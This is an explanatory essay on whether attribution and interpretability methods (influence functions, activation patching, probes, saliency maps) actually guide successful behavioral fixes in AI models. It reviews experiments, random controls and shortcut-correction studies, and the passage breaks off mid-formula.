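# Does Attribution Evidence Lead to Successful Behavioral Fixes in AI Models?

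## What attribution is, and what would show that it led to a fix

In machine learning, attribution is an estimate of how much one factor contributed to a given model output. The factor may be a word in the input, a training example, or a component of the model such as a layer. Researchers developed attribution methods mainly to explain what models do, but many also hope to use them for repair. If developers can use attribution to find the cause of a bias, a factual error or other unwanted behavior, they should be able to remove the behavior by changing that cause.

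A convincing attribution does not by itself predict a good fix. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), the interpretability company Goodfire traced a language model's harmful habit to particular training examples. Removing those examples and retraining the model cut the habit by 63% on prompts held back for testing. But Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), tried the same kind of removal on seven broader habits of a related model, and for all but one of them it generally did no better than removing examples at random. Results for components inside models vary just as much. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), found that five models commit to a wrong plus or minus sign at about the same depth, yet the same intervention flipped anywhere from 4% to 93% of those errors, depending on the model and the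 task.

### How developers train a language model, and what happens when it runs

A language model takes text and computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It writes a reply by repeating this, adding one token at a time. The model's weights, which are numbers that developers set by training, determine the computation. Even a small model has billions of weights.

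In pretraining, the first stage of training, software runs the model over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the tokens that actually came next more likely. The result is a base model, which continues text and isn't yet an assistant. A University of New Mexico explainer on language models gives the example of a user who feels overwhelmed at work and asks what to do. A base model treats the message as text to continue, and only post-training makes the model answer it.

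Post-training usually has several steps. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of models with openly available training data, lists supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. These steps follow "midtraining", a stage after pretraining that concentrates on mathematics, code and instruction-following. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on prompts paired with good responses, still by predicting the next token. Preference tuning uses two responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, and shifts probability toward the chosen one. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains directly on such pairs, without a separate model to score responses. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores can come from a model of human preferences or, in the variant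 that *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes, from a fixed rule, such as one that checks whether a mathematical answer is right.

After training the weights stay fixed, and each prediction takes one forward pass. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues go through its parts in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for changing models from the inside. The model turns every token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and sends the vectors up through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block (researchers also call the latter an MLP). The attention block consists of heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward block works on each token's vector separately, and its units are neurons. Both blocks add their output to the vector that came in, so for layer $l$, leaving out some rescaling,

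$$x^{l+1} = x^{l} + \text{attention}^{l} + \text{feedforward}^{l}$$

The running sum $x$ is called the residual stream. After the last block, the model converts the last token's vector into scores for the next token. Because the blocks only add to the stream, an analyst can split a final score into contributions from individual layers and heads. Much work on locating behaviors relies on this.

An activation is the vector that the model computes at a given layer and position. Unlike weights, activations change with the input. A property of the text, such as an angry tone, often corresponds to a direction among the activations, and a probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) can detect it. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, called latents, out of many thousands. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because, on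 the standard view, a single neuron responds to several unrelated concepts and so is hard to interpret.

### What an attribution can score, and where a developer can act

Suppose an online shop allows refunds within 30 days of purchase and uses an AI assistant to answer customers. The assistant follows this rule with polite customers but tends to offer angry ones refunds months after the deadline.

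*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attribution methods by whether they score the input, the training data or the model's components. For the shop's assistant, input attribution would give each word of a customer's message a score. The most direct way to do this is to delete a word and measure how much less likely the offer becomes. The high scores might fall on "furious" and on words in capitals. For images, the same procedure scores patches of pixels, and the scores form a heat map called a saliency map.

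Training data attribution scores the examples the model learned from. In principle a developer could leave out one example, retrain, and measure the difference, but doing this for each of a million examples would take too much compute. Influence functions estimate that difference without retraining, using the gradients of the model's error (how the error would change if each weight moved slightly) and the error's curvature. Other methods compare activations. In the shop's case, the high-scoring examples might be old transcripts in which human staff calmed a shouting customer with a late refund.

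Attribution to a place inside the model is called localization. Its most direct form changes one component during a forward pass and records the effect. If $F$ is the score of the output in question and $o$ is the component's activation, the effect of replacing $o$ with some other value $\tilde{o}$ is

$$\Delta F = F(\text{with } o \text{ replaced by } \tilde{o}) - F(\text{as computed})$$

In ablation, $\tilde{o}$ is zero or an average value, while in activation patching it comes from another run. The shop's developer could run the assistant on an angry message and on a polite version of the same message, copy one layer's activation from the polite run into the angry one, and see whether the late refund goes away. Testing each component this way takes a separate forward pass, so for large searches researchers often approximate the effect by multiplying the gradient of $F$ by the change in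 $o$. This is faster, and the approximation is good for small changes but less accurate for large ones.

The scores from any of these methods can shift between runs with different random seeds, as Zhang, Han and colleagues point out.

Knowing (or believing) what causes the late refunds, the developer can act in four places:

- The training objective. If reinforcement learning rewarded customer satisfaction alone, the developer can add a penalty for offers that break the refund rule, and train again.
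- The data. The developer can remove the transcripts with late refunds, or rewrite their endings, and retrain.
- The weights. The developer can edit one layer directly, or fine-tune only the part that the localization picked out.
- The activations. The developer can subtract the "angry customer" direction while the assistant runs, which is called steering. The weights don't change, so this is easy to undo.

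The developer may change something other than what the attribution scored. For instance, high scores on capital letters could lead the developer to add training examples in which an angry customer gets a correct refusal. The developer could also add a sentence about the 30-day rule to the assistant's instructions, which requires no attribution.

### Noticing, explaining and choosing where to intervene

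An attribution can help a developer notice a problem, explain it, or choose where to intervene, and it's easy to credit it with more than it did. Someone at the shop might look through word scores and notice that capital letters raise the chance of a refund, before any customer has complained or taken advantage of it. The relevant comparison then is whether ordinary testing would have found the problem. If the shop already knows about the late refunds, patching might explain them by showing that the customer's tone affects the offer through a certain layer. That explanation should hold up on new messages, such as a friendly one typed in capitals. Finally, the developer may use the attribution to choose which 5,000 transcripts to delete or which layer to edit.

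An attribution can help people notice and explain a behavior without helping them choose what to intervene on. If the word scores lead the shop to add a sentence to the instructions and the late refunds stop, the attribution helped, but nobody acted on a located layer or a highly scored transcript. The more common mistake is to assume that a good explanation must also be a good guide to intervention. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that the layers where a fact seems to be stored are a poor guide to which layer to edit.

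A similar gap exists between the directions that detect a behavior and those that control it. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and Park, 2026) compared the best direction for each. Measured independently, the two directions were about as unrelated as random ones, whereas they would nearly align if detection implied control. This held both for behaviors that steering could change and for those it couldn't. On one small model, turning the detection direction 15 degrees toward the controlling one made it partly effective for control, but this requires finding the controlling direction first, which the detector doesn't provide.

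### Four questions for a fix

A behavioral fix reduces an unwanted behavior on new cases without unacceptable damage elsewhere. To tell whether attribution led to one, four questions matter:

1. Does the behavior fall on held-out cases, meaning cases that played no part in finding the attribution or tuning the intervention?
2. Does it fall further than under a random control, which is the same intervention, at the same size, on randomly chosen targets?
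3. Does it fall further than under the best attribution-free baseline, such as a better prompt, ordinary fine-tuning, or a language model that reads the training data and picks out bad examples?
4. How much collateral damage does the intervention do, in correct or wanted behavior that it breaks?

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, propose similar criteria for interpretability research in general.

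The random control is the easiest of these to leave out, and leaving it out can reverse the verdict. Let $b_0$ be the rate of the behavior in the unmodified model, $b_A$ the rate after the attribution-guided intervention, and $b_R$ the rate after the random control. Then

$$b_0 - b_A = (b_0 - b_R) + (b_R - b_A)$$

The left side is the improvement over the unmodified model. On the right, $b_0 - b_R$ is the improvement the developer would have got by intervening anywhere at all, and only $b_R - b_A$ is due to the attribution.

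Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shop's developer scores 50,000 old transcripts for their influence on late refunds, removes the 5,000 with the highest scores and retrains the assistant. The test uses 200 new requests that came too late for a refund and 200 that deserved one.

| Invented example | Late refunds wrongly offered (of 200) | Valid refunds correctly granted (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
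| Unmodified assistant | 40 | 190 |
| 5,000 highest-scoring transcripts removed | 26 | 181 |
| 5,000 random transcripts removed (average of five runs) | 26 | 182 |
| One sentence added to the instructions | 12 | 188 |

Removing the transcripts identified by attribution reduced wrong offers on held-out requests by 35% compared with the unmodified assistant, but removing random transcripts did exactly as well. The attribution-based removal left 26 wrong offers, in the middle of the range of 23 to 29 from the five random runs, so the test showed no benefit from attribution. A plausible reason is that an assistant with fewer transcripts to learn from gives fewer refunds of every kind, which would also explain the missing valid refunds. The added sentence reduced wrong offers more than either removal and did less damage.

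This shows that the scores were no help in choosing what to delete, though they may still have been right. The assistant may well have learned to give in to angry customers from the 5,000 transcripts, but it could learn the same thing from thousands of others left in the data. If the removal had left only 10 wrong offers, well below the whole range for random removals and slightly below the number left after adding the sentence, the conclusion would have been different, though the developer would still have had to weigh the nine lost refunds.

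Real experiments have produced numbers much like these. Rosser and Lee trained a model on an even mix of risky financial advice and harmless conversations, and it misbehaved in 18.72% of test answers. Deleting a random half of the data lowered that rate to 13.94%. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to make a medical model catch emergencies it had missed. Suppressing concepts related to hazards corrected 17 of 85 misses, while suppressing random concepts corrected 26. Both also made the model miss more than half of the emergencies it had previously caught.

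A random control can also make an attribution look better than it is if the intervention is weak. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested a model with 1,024 attention heads on 817 questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. They used probes to find the 16 heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector at those heads made the model's answers more truthful while keeping them informative, and it worked much better than the same procedure at 16 random heads, so the localization passed question 2.

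Wang and Veitch then replaced the fixed vector with an edit optimized on pairs of true and false answers. The located heads now did about as well as tuning the full model, but often so did the same random heads that had looked useless before. Wang and Veitch also optimized edits at 24 single heads chosen at random and found five that worked as well, none of which the probes had ranked highly. The located heads' earlier advantage seems to have come mostly from using the fixed vector, a weak edit derived from the same activations as the probes. The edited model was more truthful, but a developer could have done about as well by optimizing an edit at random heads, without any localization.

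## Checking an attribution before acting on it

Checking an attribution usually takes far less work than retraining a model or editing its weights, so developers should check it first. Most methods estimate an effect instead of measuring it, and the estimate can be badly off. Some attribution scores depend much more on the input than on the model. Even a correct attribution can identify a component that is a poor place to intervene. The most useful check for that problem so far seems to be a small trial of the intervention.

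### The first-order estimate

To avoid a separate forward pass for each component, many methods multiply the gradient of the output score $F$ by the change in the activation, from $o$ to $\tilde{o}$. Written out, this first-order estimate is

$$\Delta F \approx \sum_i \frac{\partial F}{\partial o_i}\,(\tilde{o}_i - o_i)$$

The sum runs over the numbers that make up the activation. A single backward pass gives the gradients $\partial F/\partial o_i$ for all components. When applied to image pixels with zero as the replacement value, the same calculation is the saliency method called gradient times input, apart from the sign.

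The estimate treats $F$ as a straight line between the two values. Suppose a single number $o$ in the shop's assistant tracks the customer's anger, and the probability of a late refund is $F(o) = 1/(1+e^{-o})$, with slope $F(1-F)$. The developer wants to know the effect of setting $o$ to zero.

| Invented example | Mildly annoyed customer ($o = 0.2$) | Furious customer ($o = 6$) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a late refund | 0.550 | 0.998 |
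| Slope at that point | 0.2475 | 0.0025 |
| Estimated change | −0.0495 | −0.0148 |
| True change | −0.0498 | −0.4975 |

The estimate is almost exact for the mildly annoyed customer but too small by a factor of about 34 for the furious one. This is because the function is saturated for the furious customer, whose probability is already so close to 1 that slightly less anger barely changes it. A developer who ranked components by this estimate would put anger near the bottom for the messages where it matters most.

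In this example the developer could avoid the problem by scoring the log-odds of a refund, which equal $o$. But functions inside a network also saturate, and changing the scale of the output doesn't help with those. For example, if two components contribute to $F = \min(1, o_1 + o_2)$ and both activations are 1, both gradients are zero. Ablating either component alone also has no effect, because $F$ stays at 1, but ablating both lowers $F$ to 0.

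Integrated gradients, a widely used method, handles saturation by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline value to the actual one. For the furious customer, the average slope between 0 and 6 is 0.0829, and multiplying by 6 gives the correct 0.4975. With several features, the scores always add up to the total change in the output. This is useful but creates a different problem, which the impossibility results below make precise.

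### Tests on models with known faults

People long judged saliency maps for image classifiers largely by whether they looked sensible. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether the maps depended on the model at all. They replaced the weights of trained classifiers with random ones, starting from the last layer, and recomputed the maps after each step. Maps from the plain gradient changed, but those from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, stayed the same however much of the model was random. The guided backpropagation maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

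A viewer could still make out the bird in the integrated gradients map after Adebayo and colleagues randomized several blocks of the network, but the correlation between the old and new signed scores fell to zero almost immediately. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorize. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of each handwritten digit.

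Later work made the verdict on guided backpropagation less clear. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome of the random-weights test depends on the images. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. A method that fails on one dataset may therefore work on another, so a developer who wants to rely on the test should run it on their own task.

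Most faults are subtler than a random network. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted specific bugs in image classifiers and applied up to fifteen attribution methods. In one test, they put every bird in the training data against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The classifier learned this shortcut so well that it classified backgrounds alone with 97% accuracy, and the attribution maps highlighted the background. In another test, they flipped 10% of the training labels. The map for a mislabeled image looked much the same whether the model had trained on the wrong label or the right one (similarity of 0.73 to 0.99, where 1 means identical), so the maps were little help in finding the bad labels.

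They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers, and to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they would recommend each model. Participants firmly rejected the model trained on wrong labels, but mostly because its predictions were wrong, which they could see without a map. For the model with the background shortcut, most said that the map highlighted the wrong part of the image, yet many didn't act on that evidence. Their median ratings were 2, 2 and 3 for the three methods tested, and some still recommended the model. Wrong predictions may be unusually easy to spot with dog breeds, however, and people might rely more on maps in a field they don't know.

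The researchers in the birds and dogs test also knew which shortcut to look for, which developers often don't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied the harder case of an unknown shortcut, using hand and knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They trained some models to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. For hand X-rays that contained the tag, maps from the models that relied on it matched the ideal map fairly well (0.65 to 0.81). But maps from normal models, whose predictions didn't depend on the tag, also highlighted it (0.46 to 0.61), so a developer could easily conclude, wrongly, that a normal model relied on the tag. None of the methods reliably showed dependence on the blur.

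To simulate an unsuspected shortcut, they compared maps from the two kinds of model on ordinary X-rays without the tag. Three of the four methods gave scores of 0.35 to 0.39, which means weak similarity by the paper's rule of thumb, so the maps differed. But a developer with one suspect model has no clean model to compare it with, and maps of images without the tag would not reveal it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts, though it too compares models with and without the shortcut.

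A study with 200 participants gave similar results. Attribution was more useful for confirming a suspected shortcut than for raising the suspicion. People who saw only predictions gave the shortcut model a median rating of 4 out of 5. Saliency maps lowered this to 3, whether or not the researchers had warned participants about possible shortcuts. Ranked lists of influential training examples also led to a median of 3, but the normal model received the same rating. People rejected the shortcut model, with a median of 2, only when they had both a warning and a method that tests a model's sensitivity to a concept the user names.

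### What a sum of scores can't show

Integrated gradients and SHAP, another popular input attribution method, have two properties in common. Both are complete, meaning that the scores $\Phi_j$ of all features add up to the difference between the model's output on the input $x$ and its average output over some baseline distribution $\mu$:

$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu} f(X)$$

Both are also linear, meaning that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then a feature's score depends only on its own function. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that scores from any complete and linear method can be no better than guessing for predicting how the output responds when a feature changes near $x$.

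Two models with one feature each show why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, so completeness fixes the score at $f(1) - f(0)$. Model A is $f(x) = x$. Model B rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 2 at $x = 0.5$, then falls, passing through 1 at $x = 1$. The feature gets a score of 1 in both. Raising it slightly from 1 increases the output of model A and decreases the output of model B, so the developer can't infer from the positive score which way to move the feature. The general proof likewise constructs a model with any given score and any given behavior near $x$.

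The theorem makes two assumptions. The baseline must give some weight to values outside the neighborhood of interest, because that is how behavior far from $x$ gets into the score. And the class of possible models must be rich enough to join any behavior near $x$ to simple straight-line pieces elsewhere, which holds for neural networks of reasonable size. Suppose a developer uses the score to decide between two possible behaviors. Let the specificity be the worst-case chance of a correct answer among models with the first behavior, and the sensitivity the same for the second. Then

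$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

and tossing a coin does as well as this.

The theorem describes the worst case across every model in the class, and ordinary training might produce only the well-behaved ones. So Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attribution methods could tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient and two other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that scores for single features fail even on very simple functions of one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead.

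None of this makes the scores wrong as a division of the total, but they can mislead about the effect of changing one feature. A direct way to test that effect is to change the feature and run the model. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes for ten pixels that might hold a watermark. If the output never changes faster than the input, about 20,000 runs are enough to tell whether a 5% change in the pixels moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms and over 90% sensitivity. Testing a word in a customer's message can take far fewer runs. To check whether "furious" triggers the refund, the shop can delete the word and run the model again.

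### Correct localizations that are poor targets

One problem with localization inside a model is that the answer can depend on the examples used to find it. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by running the search on many random subsets of the examples and keeping only the components that the searches consistently select. If each example has a 90% chance of being left out of a subset, and a component must appear in more than 95% of the searches, the paper's theorem guarantees with high confidence that adding, removing or swapping any five examples would not change whether the component is kept. The resulting sets of components were up to 80% smaller and tended to work better on new kinds of images.

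A stable localization can still mislead, because other parts of the network may make up for the part that a developer removes. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured this compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts. They defined a layer's direct effect as what its own output adds to the score of the model's top answer, with all later layers held fixed. The total effect is how far that score falls when they ablate the layer and let later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though ablation could also disrupt later computation.

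In one study, ablating an attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the leading answer's score, also lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. A developer who ablates a layer that directly contributes 2 points might therefore see the score drop by only 0.6.

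A small ablation effect is thus weak evidence that a component is unimportant, and removing a component that produces a behavior may leave most of the behavior in place. Redundancy may also partly explain why the sign errors that Agarwal and colleagues studied were much easier to flip in some models than in others. However, McGrath and colleagues studied factual recall in one model, and unwanted behaviors may have less backup than facts. Researchers can test this by ablating the located components together and then checking whether other components contribute more.

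A separate problem with probes is that they may detect information in a model's activations that has no influence on the output in question. Galeone, Ettorre and Park measured this gap between detection and control. The shop's assistant might represent a customer's anger only to choose a soothing tone, while its refund decisions depend on something else. A probe would detect the anger just as well, but subtracting it would change the tone and not the refunds.

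In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) followed the gap through training. The study covers six open models from the Pythia family, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training and on four kinds of task. It measures detection by AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). At every model size, probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.990 by training step 1,000. The models' answers took much longer to reflect the same information. For the largest model, the AUROC of its answer scores rose from 0.524 to 0.909 only at the end of training.

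Xun then added the probe's direction to the activations and compared the effect with that of random directions of the same size. Xun found no detectable difference in 43 of the 48 combinations of model size and training step. In four, all within the first 2,000 steps, adding the probe's direction moved answers the wrong way. In one it helped, but the benefit was gone by the next checkpoint. Chance alone would produce about two exceptions among 48, so I wouldn't conclude much from any single one.

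The edit was also very small and never changed the answer score by more than 0.016, so the result doesn't rule out that a stronger edit, or one at several layers, would work. In a partial repeat on two OLMo 2 models, the same pattern appeared but was weaker. Still, the study shows that near-perfect detection doesn't guarantee that the detected direction especially influences the output.

### Forecasting a fix from a weak trial

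If neither a high score nor a good probe predicts whether an intervention will work, a developer needs another way to predict it. In *Predictive Memory Localization*, Jing, Tian and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of predictor: facts about the model's behavior before any intervention, measures of how well a direction is localized, and the result of a weak trial of the intervention.

They built 3,000 records from nine public collections of questions. One record concerns how long a chemical sample takes to lose a certain amount of polarization, with 72.0 seconds as the right answer and 56.6 as the wrong one. Each record has statements for finding a direction and ten separate test prompts. Three prompts ask about the target fact, three about closely related facts, and four about unrelated matters such as Newton's laws. The measured quantity is the answer margin, which is the log-probability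 of the right answer minus that of the wrong one:

$$m(x) = \log p(y^+ \mid x) - \log p(y^- \mid x)$$

For every record, the researchers computed four learned directions, such as the difference between average activations on right and wrong statements, and one random direction. They added each direction to the activations of Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, at layer 7 or layer 11, with strengths of ±0.1, ±0.25 and ±0.5. An effect counted only if it was larger than the effects of 95% of random directions. A result was "clean" if the target margin moved past that threshold without comparable damage to the related or unrelated prompts.

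The learned directions did slightly better than random ones. At layer 7, the best type of learned direction gave a clean result at one of the two stronger settings for 12.3% of records, compared with 8.9% for random directions. The gap was wider in two other small models, reaching 31.2% against 7.2% in Qwen3.5-2B-Base.

The main experiment used the weak trials at ±0.1 to predict eight outcomes at the stronger settings, including target effects, clean effects and both kinds of damage. It tested the predictors on records that weren't in their training data.

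| Information given to the predictor | Average AUROC, new records | Average AUROC, new datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Original answer margins and descriptive facts | 0.686 | 0.645 |
| The same, plus static localization | 0.688 | 0.644 |
| The same, plus the weak trial instead | 0.848 | 0.841 |

Static localization, which here includes measures such as how well a direction separates right from wrong statements, added almost nothing in one model and 1 to 2 points in the other two. The weak trial added about 16 points in the first model and 16 to 17 in the others.

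As expected, the response to a small dose predicts damage at a larger one. The raw response at 0.1 gave an AUROC of about 0.84, almost as good as the full predictor. Clean effects were harder to predict. The raw response alone reached 0.651, while a predictor that combined the weak responses on target, related and unrelated prompts reached 0.789. Measuring side effects during the trial, as well as the intended effect, therefore improves the prediction. A weak trial is also closely related to the first-order estimate, since the response at 0.1 divided by 0.1 approximates a slope, so it would presumably fail in the same way on a saturated component.

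Jing and colleagues then used a predictor to choose a strength, or no intervention, for each of 100 new records. Compared with one fixed strength, this reduced damage to related facts from 6.0% to 1.8% of cases when the aim was to suppress an answer, and from 5.2% to 2.2% when the aim was to strengthen one. The method took about 2.6 trial runs per case instead of 26. Much of the benefit came from not intervening, which the predictor chose in 45% of suppression cases and 39% of strengthening cases. Compared with never intervening, the gain was small for suppression and statistically unclear for strengthening.

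The larger limitation is that all these outcomes are changes in the answer margin. When the models wrote answers freely, the interventions often changed the text but didn't reliably correct wrong answers. A weak trial result can therefore help a developer avoid a bad target with little effort, but a promising result doesn't show that the intervention will fix the model's behavior.

### The checks in order

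A developer could run these checks in the order below, since failing an early one usually makes the later ones pointless.

1. Remove or replace a sample of high-scoring and low-scoring inputs or components, and compare the measured effects with the scores. This rules out a bad first-order estimate. (For training examples it means retraining without a batch of them, which is already close to the fix.)
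2. Recompute the scores on a copy of the model with random weights. If they barely change, they describe the input and not what the model learned.
3. Repeat the attribution with different prompts and random seeds, and keep what recurs. This rules out a result that depends on a few examples.
4. Train one copy of the model with a known cause of the same general kind and another without it, then apply the method to both. This rules out a method that misses such causes, or that reports them when they are absent.
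5. Ablate the located components together and measure what the remaining components contribute. This rules out compensation that would undo the fix.
6. Try the planned intervention at low strength, alongside random directions of the same size, on target prompts and unrelated ones. This rules out many directions that a probe can read but that don't affect the output, and it gives early warning of collateral damage.
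7. Have the model write complete answers to held-out prompts at the planned strength. This rules out a shift in probabilities that is too small, or of the wrong kind, to change what users see.

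## Correcting classifiers that rely on the wrong part of the input

Many early attempts to act on attributions involved image classifiers, because saliency maps make it easy to see when a prediction depends on the wrong part of a picture. The usual procedure is to find the shortcut on a map, mark it in the training images, and retrain the classifier to ignore the marked region. In the two best-known cases, researchers found the shortcut but did not go on to mark it or retrain the classifier.

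### The husky, the horse and an early repair

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, an attribution method that repeatedly hides parts of an input and fits a simple linear model to the changes in the output. In one experiment, they trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, which they chose so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier learned to detect snow. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Two were wrong, one for a husky in snow and one for a wolf without it. At first, 10 of the students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw which parts of the images LIME highlighted, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The researchers had made the classifier bad on purpose, and they didn't repair it.

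Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a shortcut that nobody had planted. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.) They compared two classifiers trained on a standard set of 9,963 photographs. For pictures of horses, the maps for a neural network highlighted the horse and rider, while the maps for an older type of classifier highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source. To check this, they cut out the tag, which greatly weakened the older classifier's "horse" prediction, and pasted it onto a picture of a Ferrari, which changed the answer from car to horse.

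They also grouped similar maps automatically, which exposed a shortcut they had missed when checking the maps by hand. The neural network recognized airplanes partly by the plain blue padding at the edges of the image. The tests in the previous section suggest that it is uncommon for attribution to reveal an unsuspected shortcut like this. Lapuschkin and colleagues showed that different padding changed the network's output, but they don't report retraining either classifier.

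The husky paper does include a repair, of a text classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues trained to tell Christian from atheist newsgroup posts. The classifier was 94.0% accurate on held-out posts but only 57.3% on websites about the same two subjects, because it relied on cues such as author names and header text. The researchers showed crowd workers the ten most important words in each of ten posts and asked which words the classifier should ignore. After three rounds of deleting the chosen words and retraining, which took just under 11 minutes of work in total, the classifiers did much better on the websites.

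The workers never saw the websites, so this was a proper held-out test. The repair also worked better when an algorithm picked a varied set of posts to show the workers than when the posts were picked at random. But no group of workers chose words without seeing attributions, so the experiment can't show how much the attributions contributed.

### Penalizing the wrong reasons

Deleting a word from a text classifier's vocabulary is easy. With images the shortcut may appear in a different place each time, and the pixels it covers are useful in other pictures. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, dealt with this by adding an attribution to the training objective:

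$$L = -\sum_{n}\sum_{k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1\sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

- The first term is the ordinary classification loss. For image $n$ and class $k$, $y_{nk}$ is 1 if the class is correct and 0 otherwise, and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability.
- The second term penalizes wrong reasons. $A_{nd}$ is 1 if a person has marked pixel $d$ of image $n$ as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how strongly the log-probabilities would respond to a slight change in that pixel. Unmarked pixels add nothing to this term.
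- The third term is a standard penalty on large weights $\theta$.

Ross and colleagues chose to shrink the gradients on irrelevant pixels instead of enlarging those on relevant ones, because a confident model should have small gradients even where it relies on the right pixels. Developers normally choose a value like $\lambda_1$ by accuracy on validation images, which can mislead them if those images also contain the shortcut, because a model that uses it will score well. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are about equal, which in most of their experiments meant a value of 1,000.

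Their main image test added a small gray square to a corner of each handwritten digit. In training, the shade of gray matched the digit, and in testing it was random. A network that reached 96% test accuracy on the plain digits reached 55% on these. The penalty restored accuracy to the plain-digit level when the squares were marked as irrelevant. In a simpler dataset with two equally good rules, the network consistently learned one rule until the researchers marked the pixels that rule used as irrelevant, and then it learned the other. Marking 50 images, or 0.2% of the data, was enough if every training batch included some of them.

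In these tests the researchers had planted the shortcut, so they knew exactly where to put the mask. They also tried using attribution to choose the mask. They trained a network, marked the pixels with the largest gradients as irrelevant, trained a second network with a penalty for relying on those pixels, and repeated the process. On the digits with gray squares, one repetition restored normal accuracy. After further repetitions, some networks began to use the squares again. The procedure produces several models that rely on different cues, and a person still has to decide which is right.

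A small gradient also doesn't prove that a model doesn't use a region, because the output may be saturated, as it was for the furious customer. A clean map after retraining is therefore weak evidence of a fix, since the training rewarded the model for producing that map. Accuracy on images where the shortcut is missing or misleading is better evidence.

### Colored patches on skin lesions

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, applied the idea to a naturally occurring shortcut. In a public collection of 21,654 skin lesion images, about half of the benign lesions have a colored patch beside them and none of the malignant ones do. A classifier trained on the collection learns to use the patch as a sign that the lesion is benign.

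Their penalty replaces the gradient with a contextual decomposition score, which splits the model's output into a part $\beta$ from a chosen group of pixels and a remainder. The training loss includes $\lambda\,|\beta - 0|$ for the pixels of each patch, which pushes the patch's contribution toward zero. The score needs only a forward pass, so it uses less memory than a gradient penalty.

| Training method | AUROC, test images without patches | AUROC, all test images |
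|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Ordinary training, patched images left out | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Penalty of Rieger and colleagues | 0.89 | 0.94 |

The new penalty did best, but it was only 0.01 better than leaving out the patched images, which requires no attribution. The standard deviation over three runs was below 0.006. The gradient penalty did poorly, perhaps partly because memory limits forced small batches and ruled out a wide search over settings.

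Rieger and colleagues also made little use of saliency maps to locate the patches. They divided each image into segments and picked out those whose color was far from typical light skin. The collection has no images of malignant lesions with patches next to them, so neither test could include the most dangerous error, which is classifying such a lesion as benign because of the patch. The penalty could help more in that case, but these results don't measure it.

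### Removing a shortcut from the activations

Some shortcuts, such as an overall tint, have no outline to mark. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, removed such shortcuts inside the network. They grouped saliency maps to find images that share a shortcut, and then trained a linear probe to tell those images from clean ones. This gives a direction $v$ of length 1. If $a$ is an activation and $z$ is the average activation of the clean images, the corrected activation is

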